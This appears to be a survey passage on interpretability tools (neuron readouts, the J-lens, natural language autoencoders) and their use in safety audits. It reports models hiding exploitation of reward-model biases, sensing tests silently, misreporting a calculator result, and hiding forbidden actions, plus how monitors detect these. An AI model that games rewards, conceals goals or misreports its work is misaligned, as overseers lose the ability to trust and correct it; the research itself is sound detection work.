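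### What a neuron writes

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a neuron that promotes "John" in two prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is easy to name, even though its triggers look unrelated and its automatic description doesn't mention John.

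To translate these vectors into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Whereas the logit lens ignores the remaining layers, the J-lens first estimates what they usually do. It computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how each entry of a later activation responds to each entry of the earlier one, and averages it over many token positions:

readout = unembedding × average Jacobian × vector

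Suppose an early activation in the two-number classifier is (1, 1). The logit lens gives a joy logit of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. If the remaining layers on average double the first number and leave the second unchanged, the J-lens gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

An average can be wrong for a particular input, and some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It still uses a single matrix per layer, so it takes little compute to apply. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

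Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

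The 1% figure comes from a test that is too narrow to establish whether neurons are polysemantic. The "John" neuron passes this test, although its activation alone doesn't distinguish text about passwords from text about the Bible. This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting which word the neuron promotes, but a monitor that used the neuron to detect password-cracking would raise false alarms on text about the Bible.

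In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their triggers, descriptions and J-lens readouts. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. None of these uses required a dictionary or labelled examples, so neurons are a sensible baseline for any new SAE.

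### Objections to the neuron results

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend on which texts were used in its tests. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that ordinary text doesn't reveal. The post asks for tests on random words, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This standard seems fair, but the four tests in the table don't show whether neuron descriptions meet it.

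Interpretable neurons also don't make SAEs unnecessary. Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expects models to compress many concepts into the residual stream but not into feed-forward neurons. Her reasons are that far more information has to share the residual stream, and that compression everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read feed-forward blocks neuron by neuron but would still need a dictionary, or something like it, for the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect individual entries to mean anything.

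Comparisons with SAEs also conflict. Arora and colleagues found that neurons were about as sparse as SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer graphs from transcoders, while Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features separated concepts better. The studies used different models and measures, so the choice probably depends on whether the user wants to trace a computation or detect a concept.

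### Descriptions in ordinary English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer takes an activation and generates a description of up to a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor estimates the activation from the description alone.

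The verbalizer receives an activation inside a fixed prompt, in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor receives the resulting description inside another fixed prompt and converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Training minimises the mean squared error between the estimate and the original, as in an SAE, but without a sparsity penalty.

Unmodified copies produce nonsense because they have never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, then use reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

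Suppose the verbalizer writes two descriptions of the activation (2.2, 1.6), ignoring that NLAs rescale every activation to length 1. The reconstructor produces (1.2, 1.6) from "intense writing" and (2.0, 1.5) from "an excited announcement". The squared errors are 1.00 and 0.05, so training favours the second description without checking whether the text was actually an announcement.

The two copies could develop a private code. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training discourages this by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from the writing style it had after the initial stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning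 of the text. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance, up from 30–40% after the initial stage.

An NLA can suggest explanations that nobody thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

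The researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time.

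### What NLAs added to audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to find out whether the models suspected a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

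We can't check these rates against what the model "really" believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards thinking it was in a test raised the rates, and steering it away lowered them. More realistic prompts generally lowered them too. The rates are still best used for comparisons, because the method marks a whole transcript as test-aware if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggests awareness. In the blackmail test, NLAs detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

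The most direct comparison with SAEs used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Documents about a fictional Oxford paper had taught it that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide this. An AI auditor then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting them.

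Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on general text.

This is a clear advantage over the SAE, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA added nothing when the auditor could search only the pretraining text, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional paper almost immediately. It did help auditors who could search all the training data, since they looked mainly in the data from later training, which didn't include the paper. An NLA from a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who trains only one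 NLA could miss the answer.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional paper. When it mentioned reward-model bias, some of that knowledge may have come from its weights and not from the activation. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what one activation represents, though it hardly matters to an auditor looking for a secret.

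### When a fluent description is wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For the rabbit poem, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims remained common throughout training, while the writing got worse.

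Low reconstruction error doesn't show that an NLA's explanations are true. A false statement can help the reconstructor if the verbalizer makes it consistently for similar activations, just as a wrong name for a colour works between two people who both use it. In an extreme case, from experiments with a small Qwen model, NLAs that started from deliberately false summaries eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as ordinary NLAs, although nearly all their claims were still false.

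Claims about the text are at least easy to check. Claims about the model's reasoning aren't, and they are usually the reason for using an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two rough guides to reliability, both tested only on claims about the text:

- Broad themes were more often correct than names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more often true.

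Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

Answers to direct questions about an activation can be unreliable. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer such questions, for example whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. A leading question suggests a plausible answer to the oracle, a hint that an NLA doesn't receive.

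*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which one model reconstructs the source text from an activation without access to the question, and a second model answers the question using only that reconstruction. This prevents the question from influencing the readout. However, recovering the input text is easier to verify, and less informative, than finding out how the model under study uses it.

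NLAs may be more dependable for comparing two versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of these versions. An NLA also worked on lightly fine-tuned models without being retrained, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. However, descriptions of a model's real motives can't be checked against a known answer, as the secret word could be.

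Another limit is compute. If an NLA writes 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation takes 300,000 tokens. It makes sense to read descriptions at a few important points, look for repeated themes, and test the resulting idea with another method. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported its own answer of 491 although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, so the dictionary was still useful for checking an idea that came from the NLA.

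### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic did much of the work that made SAEs popular, but its interpretability team no longer focuses on explaining whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's long-term aim had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but that over the past year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

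One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which part of the context influenced it.

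The change also reflects which methods have worked. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors of its production models on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
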